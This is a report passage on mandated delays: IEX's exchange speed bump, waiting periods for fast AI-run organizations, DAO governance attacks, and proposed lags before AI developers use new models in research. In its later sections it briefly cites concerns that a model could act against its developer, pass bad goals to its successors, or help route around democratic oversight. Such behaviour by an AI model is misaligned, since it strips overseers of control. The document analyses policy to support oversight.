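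The timeline assumes the fastest possible trader, who learns of the change instantly and whose order reaches the coil at once. The 300-microsecond figure comes from UVA Darden's *Innovations for Fairer Markets* and leaves IEX 50 microseconds to spare.

### Why the exemption does the work

Delaying everyone equally would achieve nothing here. Let *s* be the time at which the fast trader's order reaches IEX, and *m* the time at which a market maker's cancellation does, both counted from the price change. Without a delay, the trader wins if *s* < *m*. With a delay of *D* for both, the trader wins if

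*s* + *D* < *m* + *D*,

which is the same condition. If the trader arrives at 200 microseconds and the cancellation at 210, the coil turns these into 550 and 560. IEX delays cancellations along with everything else, so the coil does not help a market maker who posts an ordinary order there and tries to change it.

IEX reprices pegged orders itself, and its repricing instruction doesn't pass through the coil that delays traders' orders. A trader can trade at the old price only if their order clears the coil before IEX reprices. The coil adds 350 microseconds, so if IEX reprices 300 microseconds after the market price changes, a trader reacting to that change will be too late.

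The exemptions therefore drew criticism when IEX applied to become an exchange. IEX had planned to exempt its own routing service, which forwards orders to other exchanges, from the delay. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) called this an unfair advantage. IEX changed its application so that its router would face the same delay as an outside broker's, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors’ Exchange, LLC* (2016). Critics also objected that protecting only hidden orders would reward traders for concealing prices that other investors rely on.

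The SEC approved the exchange on 17 June 2016, after receiving 474 comments. NYSE then proposed the same 350-microsecond delay for a small exchange of its own, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American* reports. NYSE dropped the delay in 2019.

### Extending the protection to visible orders

In 2020 the SEC allowed IEX to protect publicly displayed orders too, through an order type called D-Limit. It relies on the crumbling quote indicator, a published formula that uses data from other exchanges to predict when the best price is about to change. When the indicator turns on for a stock, it stays on for two milliseconds, and IEX usually makes the price of D-Limit orders a penny worse for incoming traders before the predicted change is complete.

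Citadel Securities, a large high-speed trader and market maker, sued over the SEC's approval. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022), relying mainly on one comparison. The indicator was on for an average of 1.64 seconds a day, or 0.007% of the trading day, yet 24% of the trading against IEX's displayed orders took place in that time. In other IEX figures, the indicator was on for as much as 0.125% of the day in the turbulent month of March 2020, and 22% of displayed trading took place in that time. Even then, trading while the indicator was on was about 175 times as dense as it would have been if spread evenly over the day.

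Citadel replied that a large ordinary order, sent to several exchanges at once, can turn the indicator on. The court answered that brokers can send IEX its part slightly early, so that all the parts arrive together. Citadel had a point about the data, since a burst of ordinary buying also moves prices, and the percentages can't be used to identify who was trading. But few firms can time their orders to a two-millisecond window, and the judges had to decide only whether the SEC's reading was reasonable.

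They also had to decide whether a delayed order can execute "immediately". Under the order protection rule, an exchange may not trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, but the rule covers only quotes that traders can execute immediately and automatically. The court accepted a negligible delay, reasoning that IEX operates as though it were 38 miles farther away.

### Delays for one side only

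An exchange can also protect market makers by exempting them from the delay, so that they can cancel their quotes while everyone else's orders are still delayed. Cboe EDGA, another American exchange, proposed this, but the SEC rejected the proposal in February 2020.

| Design | What waits | What is exempt | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX pegged orders | All incoming messages, for 350 microseconds | IEX's repricing of hidden orders | The SEC approved it in 2016 |
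| IEX D-Limit | The same | IEX's repricing of displayed orders when its formula signals a change | The SEC approved it in 2020, and a court upheld it in 2022 |
| Cboe EDGA | Orders that accept a posted price, for 4 milliseconds | Market makers' own changes, all day | The SEC refused it in 2020 |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | Most incoming orders, for a random 1–3 milliseconds | Sufficiently large orders that only post a price | It began in 2015 |
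| Frequent batch auctions | All orders, until the next auction | Nothing | Taiwan used a slow version until 2020 |

EDGA's delay was about 11 times as long as IEX's, and Cboe had produced no evidence of latency arbitrage on its exchange. More importantly, IEX reprices orders by a fixed formula during a tiny part of the day, whereas market makers on EDGA could have used the four milliseconds to reconsider any quote for any reason.

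If a pension fund tries to buy a large block of shares on several exchanges at once, market makers on the delayed exchange can see the purchases elsewhere and withdraw their offers before the fund's order arrives. The fund then cannot buy the shares it saw advertised, even though it wasn't exploiting an outdated price.

*The Value of a Millisecond*, by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues (2017), found signs that after TSX Alpha introduced a delay, its market makers became more profitable by avoiding large informed orders, while trading conditions worsened across the Canadian market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, by Lisa Anderson and colleagues (2018), found no evidence that the redesign changed trading costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study can fully isolate the effect of the delay, and the size of any loss elsewhere is less clear than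 the reason Alpha's market makers gained.

### Replacing the queue with an auction

Budish and colleagues blame the race on exchanges handling orders one by one as they arrive. They propose that exchanges collect all the orders that arrive within, say, a tenth of a second and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at a single price.

Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at $10.00, and news makes them each worth $10.01. On today's exchanges, the first of ten fast traders to respond buys them all at the old price. In an auction, the ten must outbid each other, which pushes the price towards $10.01, and the market maker can cancel the offer at any time before the auction. The New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes this as a change from competition on speed to competition on price.

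Being faster still helps if news breaks just before an auction, when the fast trader can react in time and the slow one can't. If the fast trader is ahead by *δ* and the exchange holds an auction every *τ*, this happens in a share of cases equal to

*δ* ÷ *τ*.

A lead of 10 microseconds matters in one case in 10,000 when the interval is 100,000 microseconds. Nobody needs an exemption, because the order of arrival within each interval no longer matters.

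In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that auctions would make the market less prone to very brief crashes, partly because the auctions give computers the time they need. The drawback is an average wait of a twentieth of a second.

A bigger obstacle is that one exchange can't easily change alone. While it collects orders, its competitors keep trading, and investors who want to sell immediately can go to them. Firms that profit from the races also have good reason to oppose a change. Taiwan's main exchange held auctions every five seconds but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In Europe, Cboe offers auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its ordinary market, so investors can choose them without making everyone else wait.

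### What has happened to trading costs

The evidence on IEX is mostly favorable. In early 2017, traders who posted prices there for shares of small and medium-sized companies had some of the smallest losses from adverse price moves on any major American exchange. For large companies, the result depended on how long after each trade one measured the price. These comparisons measure the exchange as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of the coil's delay from the effect of which traders choose IEX.

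Edwin Hu's *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) uses a better comparison. IEX started as a private trading venue and moved stocks to its new exchange in stages, so Hu could compare those that had moved with those that hadn't yet. Across the market, trading costs fell and prices became more accurate. But IEX already had its coil as a private venue, and the move changed whether other exchanges had to respect its displayed prices. Hu's results are therefore good evidence against opponents' fear that a delayed exchange would harm the wider market, but weaker evidence that the delay itself does good.

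In Aldrich and Friedman's model (*Order Protection through Delayed Messaging*, 2019), the delay lowers the cost of a trade but usually makes investors wait longer in the queue of protected orders. Spreads alone don't measure that wait. An investor who gets a better price on the orders that trade may still do worse overall if other orders never trade.

There is also a limit to how far IEX's method could spread, because IEX gets the right price from other exchanges, and somebody has to trade at a new price before IEX can copy it. This limit matters little while IEX is small.

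### IEX in 2025 and 2026

IEX handles only about 3% of American share trading, according to the Eleventh Circuit. That figure would probably be larger if investors and market makers wanted only protection from fast traders. IEX also pays rebates for visible orders, and in 2026 it told the SEC that it would add an eighth rebate tier.

In May 2026, IEX added its own displayed prices to the crumbling quote indicator's data so that the indicator would catch unstable prices in more situations (PolicyRisk's *IEX Fine-Tunes Math Rule for Smoother Stock Quote Handling* (2026)). The SEC may make a larger change. It has proposed abolishing the order protection rule and took comments until 17 August, according to PolicyRisk's *IEX Joins the Line Updating Rules for Texas Exchange* (2026). Without that rule, brokers could more easily ignore IEX's displayed prices. This would weaken Citadel's complaint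 that the rules force the whole market to deal with a delayed exchange, but IEX could also lose business.

IEX is expanding mainly into options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price by a certain date. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options, compared with 11,000 stocks. When one stock's price moves, a market maker may have to change thousands of option prices, and a faster trader can trade at any of the old prices before the market maker changes it.

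The SEC approved IEX Options in September 2025. The exchange uses the same 350-microsecond delay, and a formula cancels or reprices the quotes of market makers who choose the protection. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* notes that the SEC acknowledged that this directly benefits these firms over other traders.

Citadel sued again, this time with a stronger objection. The formula acts only when an outdated price would hurt the market maker. If the price has moved in the market maker's favor, IEX lets the customer trade at the old one. The court upheld the approval on 29 May 2026. It accepted the SEC's argument that market makers bear unusual risks because they must keep quoting prices, and that other investors would benefit if these firms offered better prices in return.

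There was less evidence than in 2022 because the options exchange had not opened, so there were no trades to examine. The SEC relied partly on letters from five market makers, one of which said it spent at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to faster traders. These firms know the problem well, but they also stand to gain from the rule. IEX estimated that the formula would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, though for some options the figure reached 0.2%, or about 47 seconds. OCC (2026), the clearing house for American options, announced on 5 October 2026 that it would settle trades for the new exchange.

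### How long is long enough

The lead that a speed bump has to cancel depends on how fast the competing machines are, not on how fast people react. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to respond to a signal, some 700 times as long as IEX's delay, so a human trader watching a screen would still lose every race on IEX. Such a trader is safe there only if the exchange's software reprices their orders for them.

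The same arithmetic would apply to two AI-run companies competing for a contract. If one could answer an offer a second before the other, collecting bids for a minute and then comparing them on price would nearly always make that lead worthless. But both companies would still decide in seconds, and no official would have time to read either bid.

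## Does a fixed wait slow an organization that acts continuously and in parallel?

A wait of several weeks, unlike a delay of a minute, gives people time to think. It also removes most of the advantage of speed if the organization has one project and must finish each step before starting the next. An organization with thousands of projects under way loses much less of that advantage.

### One project at a time

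Suppose that a project takes a conventional company *W* days of work that no law delays, followed by a legal wait of *T* days. An organization that works *s* times as fast finishes in

*W* ÷ *s* + *T* days.

The table uses 300 days of work and a 30-day wait.

| Speed of work | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total | Times as fast overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30 | 330 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 5.5 |
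| 100 | 3 | 30 | 33 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 | 30.3 | 10.9 |

The faster organization can be at most 11 times as fast overall as the conventional company, because 330 ÷ 30 = 11. Going from a hundredfold to a thousandfold speed saves less than three days.

This result is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer. If a share *p* of a job can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole job can never go more than 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) times as fast. Here *p* is 300 ÷ 330, or about 91%, so the limit is 11 times as fast.

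Amdahl's law also limits teams of AI agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that adding agents brought almost no gain on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Even on tasks that agents could mostly split up, the teams' speedups stayed well below the law's limit. A real organization would probably also fall short of the speeds in the table.

Lawmakers could instead choose the pace they want and calculate the wait from it. To hold the hundredfold faster organization to twice the conventional company's pace, they would need a wait of 294 days, nearly as long as the conventional company's work itself takes. The conventional company would then take 594 days instead of 330, so the law would greatly slow the companies it wasn't aimed at.

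Several short waits can slow an organization more than one wait if each step depends on the result of the last. If five steps each require a 30-day wait, and the hundredfold faster organization can't file for a step before finishing the previous one, it needs 3 + 5 × 30 = 153 days. If it can describe all five steps in a single filing, it needs 33 days.

### Many projects at once

The calculation so far concerns latency, the time one act takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of acts an organization finishes per unit of time, and a wait doesn't limit it. If an organization always has *N* filings pending, it finishes *N* of them every *T* days, a rate of

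*N* ÷ *T* per day.

An organization that must wait 30 days before each act completes about 12 acts a year if it keeps one filing pending at a time. With 100 pending it completes about 1,200, and with 10,000 about 120,000, though each act still takes 30 days.

An organization that files steadily loses output to the wait only at the start. If it files one act a day under a 30-day wait, it completes nothing for the first 30 days and then one act a day for as long as it keeps filing. In the first year it completes 335 acts instead of 365. In every later year it completes as many as it would have with no wait.

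A conventional company can also work on many projects at once, but it has to hire and manage a team for each. An AI-run organization can start another copy of its software if it can pay for the computing power. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, to argue that agents can handle more routine problems in the same time, rather than solve a fixed problem faster. That is nearly as useful as extra speed to an organization that wants to buy a thousand small businesses.

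### Filing for many options, filing early and not filing

An organization can also shorten its wait for a usable plan by filing for many plans at once and carrying out only one. Suppose market conditions change so quickly that a plan has only a 20% chance of still being worthwhile after a 30-day wait. An organization that files for one plan at a time will need five attempts on average, or 150 days, to find one still worth carrying out. An organization that files for 20 at once has about a 99% chance of finding at least one within 30 days, if the plans' prospects are independent.

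Twenty filings at the lowest American merger fee, $35,000, would cost $700,000, which is little compared with the cost of delaying a large deal by four months. American merger law still makes the strategy difficult, because the parties to a negotiated deal must sign at least a letter of intent before they file and swear that they intend in good faith to complete the deal. A waiting-period law without such a rule would let an organization collect permissions and decide later which to use.

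Filing early reduces the delay even for a single act. If an organization foresees the need to act and files *a* days before it is ready, a wait of *T* days delays it by only *T* − *a* days, or not at all if *a* is at least *T*. With a 30-day wait, an organization that files 25 days ahead is delayed by five days. Companies already file early through shelf registrations, and device makers do so through change control plans.

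Filing early helps slow companies at least as much as fast ones. If the law lets both companies in the first example file on the day they start work, the conventional company finishes in 300 days instead of 330, because the 30-day wait ends before the work does. The organization that works a hundred times faster finishes its work in three days and then waits another 27. It can save more time only by filing before it starts work, which requires predicting what it will want next month.

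The remaining strategy is to use a route that requires no filing, which becomes more attractive as an organization gets faster. Suppose a company can either buy a competitor, which takes 300 days of work and a 30-day wait, or build the same business itself, which takes 900 days of work and no wait. A conventional company saves 570 days by buying. An organization that works 100 times faster would need 33 days to buy the competitor but only nine to build the business.

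In general, if the route without a wait takes *V* days of work at conventional speed, it is quicker once

*s* > (*V* − *W*) ÷ *T*.

In the example, that happens at 20 times conventional speed. The extra work of avoiding a gate therefore deters fast companies less than ordinary ones. The calculation assumes that software can speed up all 900 days of work. If building the business means constructing a factory or winning over customers, much of that time won't shrink, and buying may still be quicker.

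### When a wait binds

A wait slows an organization only under certain conditions. The delayed act must be on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when the whole project ends. The table pairs each condition with cases from the regimes described earlier.

| Condition | A case where it holds | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The act is on the critical path | A drug maker can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it | A merger has to wait longer for a foreign regulator anyway |
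| Each step depends on the last | A phase 2 trial needs the safe dose from phase 1 | A chain buys 20 clinics from 20 unrelated owners |
| No ungated substitute exists | A new drug has no other general route to the American market | Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers |
| Filings are limited | The NIH accepts six applications a year from each lead researcher | JD Nova applied to sell 4.5 million e-cigarette products |
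| Someone uses the time | The FTC investigates a merger after a second request | The CFTC let new event contracts trade without a public-interest review |

A wait can still slow an organization if nobody uses the time, but the delay does little good. Drug approval meets all five conditions better than any of the other gates, which is probably why even a very fast company would struggle to hurry through it.

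A limit on pending filings is the easiest of these conditions for lawmakers to create. If an organization may have only two filings pending at once, a 30-day wait limits it to about 24 acts a year, and a 60-day wait to about 12. Lengthening the wait reduces the number of acts per year only when there is such a cap.

### A required human signature

A law could also require a named person to study and sign each act. If this takes eight hours and a person works 1,600 hours a year, one person can sign 200 acts a year. An organization that always has 1,000 filings pending would complete about 12,000 a year, so it would need about 60 people to sign them. Unlike the wait, this requirement adds human work for every additional act.

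*The Novelty Bottleneck* models human judgment as a limit on speed. In this model, agents can do the routine parts of a task in parallel, but a person has to handle whatever is new, so the new part limits the overall speed-up as the unimproved part does in Amdahl's law. If 5% of the work in the first example needs a person, those 15 days stay at human speed, and the hundredfold faster organization takes about 48 days instead of 33.

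The paper's simulations illustrate this model but don't prove it. The share of work that needs a person may shrink as AI improves, but a legal requirement would keep some human work in the process even if the AI no longer needed help.

Requiring a signature would not ensure that the person thought about the decision. At one minute per act, one person could sign all 12,000 in about 200 hours, or five weeks of work. Competition would encourage such quick approval. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published debate with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a world in which people are chief executives on paper but have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. Making signatories personally liable for harm would give them a reason to read more carefully, though some would probably have another AI system do the reading.

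### Delays enforced by code

Some organizations already use software to carry out decisions after a delay written into the code. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its members vote with tokens that anyone can usually buy. A DAO shows what a wait achieves when a program acts as soon as the time is up, though it is not necessarily run by AI, since people generally write the proposals and cast the votes.

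*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half hold binding votes on the blockchain. Nine of those 24 carry out an approved change with no delay, and the other 15 wait between one and three days. Most of the remaining DAOs vote off the blockchain, and a few trusted people have to sign before an approved change is carried out.

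The delay gives people who dislike a change time to take their money out before it takes effect. It also allows time to reconsider. Aave, a lending service, has canceled nine proposals after they passed.

Beanstalk, which ran a digital currency, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority adopt a proposal after one day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to take the organization's funds, and no one effectively reviewed it during that day. The attacker then used borrowed money to gain a temporary majority, and the software paid out immediately. Users lost about $77 million, according to Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022).

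According to the security firm Halborn, the one-day delay was meant to give people a chance to prevent such attacks, but the proposal apparently went unnoticed. Noticing it might not have been enough to stop the attack. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that members could not review the proposal's code because it was not yet on the blockchain when the attacker submitted the proposal.

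The wait also came at the wrong point, between the proposal and the vote. There was no wait between the vote and the payment, so the money was gone before anyone could see who controlled the majority.

Members of Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing investment portfolios, did react in time to an attack in November 2023. According to Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) in *SoK*, an attacker bought tokens and proposed to take control of the remaining funds. One of the founders publicly asked members to vote against the proposal, and they narrowly defeated it.

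Six days after the first attempt, a second attacker tried with more tokens, and the members could not outvote them. But an earlier proposal by the members would have locked the funds away forever, leaving the attacker with nothing to gain. After negotiations, the attacker withdrew for about $10,000. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to luck, but the members could not have used that luck without the delay before the proposals took effect.

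A longer wait failed at Synthetify, where votes lasted seven days but the DAO had been inactive for months. Over two months in 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then passed a proposal that took the funds. Low attention is common even in active DAOs. Across the 26 that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, voters used an average of only 5% of all tokens.

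The power to stop a proposal seems to matter as much as the time to read it. Pahari and colleagues count ten attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. They report that five failed, and that in each of those five a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. Yuan Finance lost its funds because somebody there who had a veto didn't use it. Ten cases are too few to show how well vetoes work, and at Indexed Finance ordinary members' votes stopped the first attempt.

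A wait can also give people time to bargain when nobody has a veto. At Compound, another lending service, a group that had bought a large number of tokens narrowly won a vote in July 2024. About 82% of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to respond. Before the software carried out the proposal, the group agreed to cancel it as part of a compromise. Compound's members then voted to create a veto.

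Many DAOs also limit filings by allowing each account only one open proposal, but a member can use several accounts. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest limiting how much each proposal may spend, which controls throughput more directly. If a proposal may spend at most 2% of the treasury's current balance and members may adopt only one a week, an attacker who won every vote would need about eight months to take half of the money.

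Longer delays also have a drawback, because a DAO that runs a lending service may need to change its rules quickly when markets move. Beanstalk had created its emergency procedure for such changes.

### Do institutions slow AI, or do fast actors go around them?

Other things besides legal waits slow a new technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly. In their view, regulation limits how fast AI is adopted for dangerous uses, and almost all other uses spread only as fast as people and organizations change their habits.

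Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical example. Factory owners gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Those hours have surely increased since, so the figure is weaker evidence now than when they published it in 2025.

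They add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy, and that societies probably won't let AI developers run many more of these. This part of their argument fits the model above best, since faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to hospitals' slow and disappointing experience with software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their hospitals. Those doctors were using what this report calls an ungated substitute.

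Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that such figures give little information about how people use AI. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently used different questions, and neither measured how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

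The AI Futures Project also argues that AI developers face little regulation and could use very capable AI to influence officials and cut red tape. An organization could then shorten a wait by persuading officials to change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That reply is convincing for a clinical trial, which takes time whatever officials think, but less so for a statutory deadline, which a legislature can change quickly.

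They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly without people (recursive self-improvement). In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan again defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization in November to study what holds AI's effects back. They call existing institutions an important source of stability but say these institutions need serious reforms.

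In the debate with Narayanan, Cotra distinguished between when AI takes over the last job and when it first has explosive consequences, a distinction that explains much of the disagreement. AI will take over the last job only when the most conservative hospitals and law firms accept it, which could take a long time. The first explosive consequences could come from whoever moves fastest, and regulation does less to restrain people who intend harm. The economy as a whole could therefore change slowly while a few organizations change quickly.

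Amodei worries that slow regulators will hold up good drugs. He also fears that AI could suddenly give someone enormous power "while routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight", and a waiting period that starts with a filing would not delay someone who can seize power without filing anything.

How much a given wait achieves also depends on how fast the world changes during it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring this by progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robots. The measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all of the scientists' thinking. If the number is ten, a 30-day review will span about ten months of progress at the old pace, and the officials' information may be out of date when they decide. Skeptics expect a number close to one, in which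 case the review will span only about one month of progress.

Narayanan told Cotra that it was premature to think about companies run entirely by AI, because nobody yet knows enough to imagine such a world. Cotra asked how he would respond to evidence that AI developers were letting AI systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move significant sums of money. He said it would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views, and he strongly supported letting outsiders see whether this was happening.

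## How much would a waiting period slow AI developers?

AI developers may be the first large companies to let AI run much of their work, because they use each new model to help build the next. In November 2026 Amodei proposed making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model this way. Forecasters who simulated the idea expect it to delay the most capable AI by a few months.

Lawmakers could put a wait at three different points in a model's life.

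| What the developer must wait to do | Example | What it may do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model to the public | China's registration of public chatbots | Use the model inside the company, even to build its successor |
| Use the model inside the company | A proposed wait of 10 to 90 days | Test the model for safety and go on training it |
| Use the model to improve later models | Anthropic's 14-day trial | Sell the model and use it for other work |

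Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it. A deployment lag is a required wait between training a model and using it for a given purpose, such as AI research.

### Waits before public release

China has the clearest approval rule. Under its 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could sway public opinion. The assessment largely concerns forbidden content. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a company can use an unreleased model to do research as soon as it is trained.

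The United States has no general rule requiring AI developers to wait before releasing a model. A Senate bill would have given reviewers access to new models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it in September 2026. Outside testers have usually had less time than that. The longest access documented for a recent model in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* was apparently for OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, received four weeks before its August 2025 release. METR spent three of those weeks on active testing. Under an EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

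The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, it advocates steps like those Anthropic has taken with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly an employee's access to a company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk report before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models). New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027, but neither law sets a waiting period.

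By about the end of June 2026, American officials had also used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project. Anthropic itself had kept another model, Claude Mythos, from the public for four months. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

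A waiting period before release does not cover what happens inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that staff could misuse an unreleased model, the model could act against its developer's intentions, and thieves could steal it.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that waiting periods before release may do more harm than good. If a model with bad goals automates AI research, it can pass those goals to its successors, and officials who examine a later model before release may be too late. Meanwhile, the public sees only older models and has less reason to demand action. The post concedes that holding models back probably reduces misuse by customers in the short term, and that early release would help competitors with their own research. A waiting period is therefore a reasonable precaution against customers who want help with a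 bioweapon, but it does little to slow a developer's research.

### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei's proposal applies to the research itself. He notes that AI companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which would then build its own, without anyone being involved or understanding the result. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and he thinks no company should let it.

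Amodei suggests separating the two with a waiting period during which developers may not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. The period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. He calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

The proposal works like notify and wait, since the developer may go ahead when the waiting period ends. But Amodei also wants government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, so an agency that found something alarming during the wait could act on it. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

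Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period as an experiment. When it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company is also delaying the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making an AI system behave as people intend).

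Fourteen days includes ten business days, half the time listed as appropriate for most evaluations in the EU code. Anthropic's testers can start before training ends, but they would have little time to study the finished model. The trial may be more useful for learning how a company keeps its newest model away from researchers who want to use it.

### How long the forecasters expect the delay to be

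*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect of a waiting period within days of Amodei's essay. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
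| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

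Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in an AI system, which Lifland calls generous. The six-week delay achieves so little because the company's research continues in the meantime, so the training run starts with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay.

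The two forecasts don't confirm each other, since both use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The model includes a prediction of when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to make this prediction by measuring how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies and extending the trend.

Changing one assumption can move the forecast dates by far more than any of these waits. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the model to assume that AI will be slow to learn which experimental results have real value, because this is hard to measure. With no wait, this change moves the forecast date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The forecasts are therefore better evidence about how a wait works than about when AI will reach these capabilities.

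### Why the previous model limits the effect

During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only a little worse. In the latency model, the previous model is an ungated substitute.

Let *T* be the wait in days, *a* the speed of research with the old model and *b* the speed with the new one. During the wait the company completes *a* × *T* of research, which the new model would have completed in *a* × *T* ÷ *b* days. The wait therefore costs

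*T* × (1 − *a* ÷ *b*) days.

A 60-day wait delays research by five or six days if the new model would make research 10% faster, by 30 days if it would double the speed, and by 54 days if it would make research ten times as fast.

These losses add up over successive models. Suppose each model takes 360 days of research at the original speed and doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. The table shows when the fifth model is ready.

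| Wait before research use | Fifth model ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 698 | None |
| 14 days | Day 726 | 28 days |
| 60 days | Day 810 | 112 days |
| 90 days | Day 855 | 157 days |
| 270 days | Day 1,080 | 382 days |

These figures are invented, but they show why the total delay can be longer than one waiting period and still much shorter than the waiting period multiplied by the number of models.

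The sixth and seventh models arrive within 17 days of the fifth without a wait, but take more than 50 days with a 60-day wait. The wait delays a company little while AI contributes little to research, and most when each model greatly accelerates work on the next. This pattern supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod.

Faster researchers may not speed up progress in proportion, because they also need computing power (compute) to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

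labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If a new model doubles research labor, whether human or AI, progress speeds up by only 46%, and a 60-day wait sets the developer back 19 days instead of 30. Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. If Anthropic gave its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute are a better form of regulation.

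### Longer lags and limits on compute

In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. In the invented example, nine months delays the fifth model by about a year, more than three times the delay caused by 60 days.

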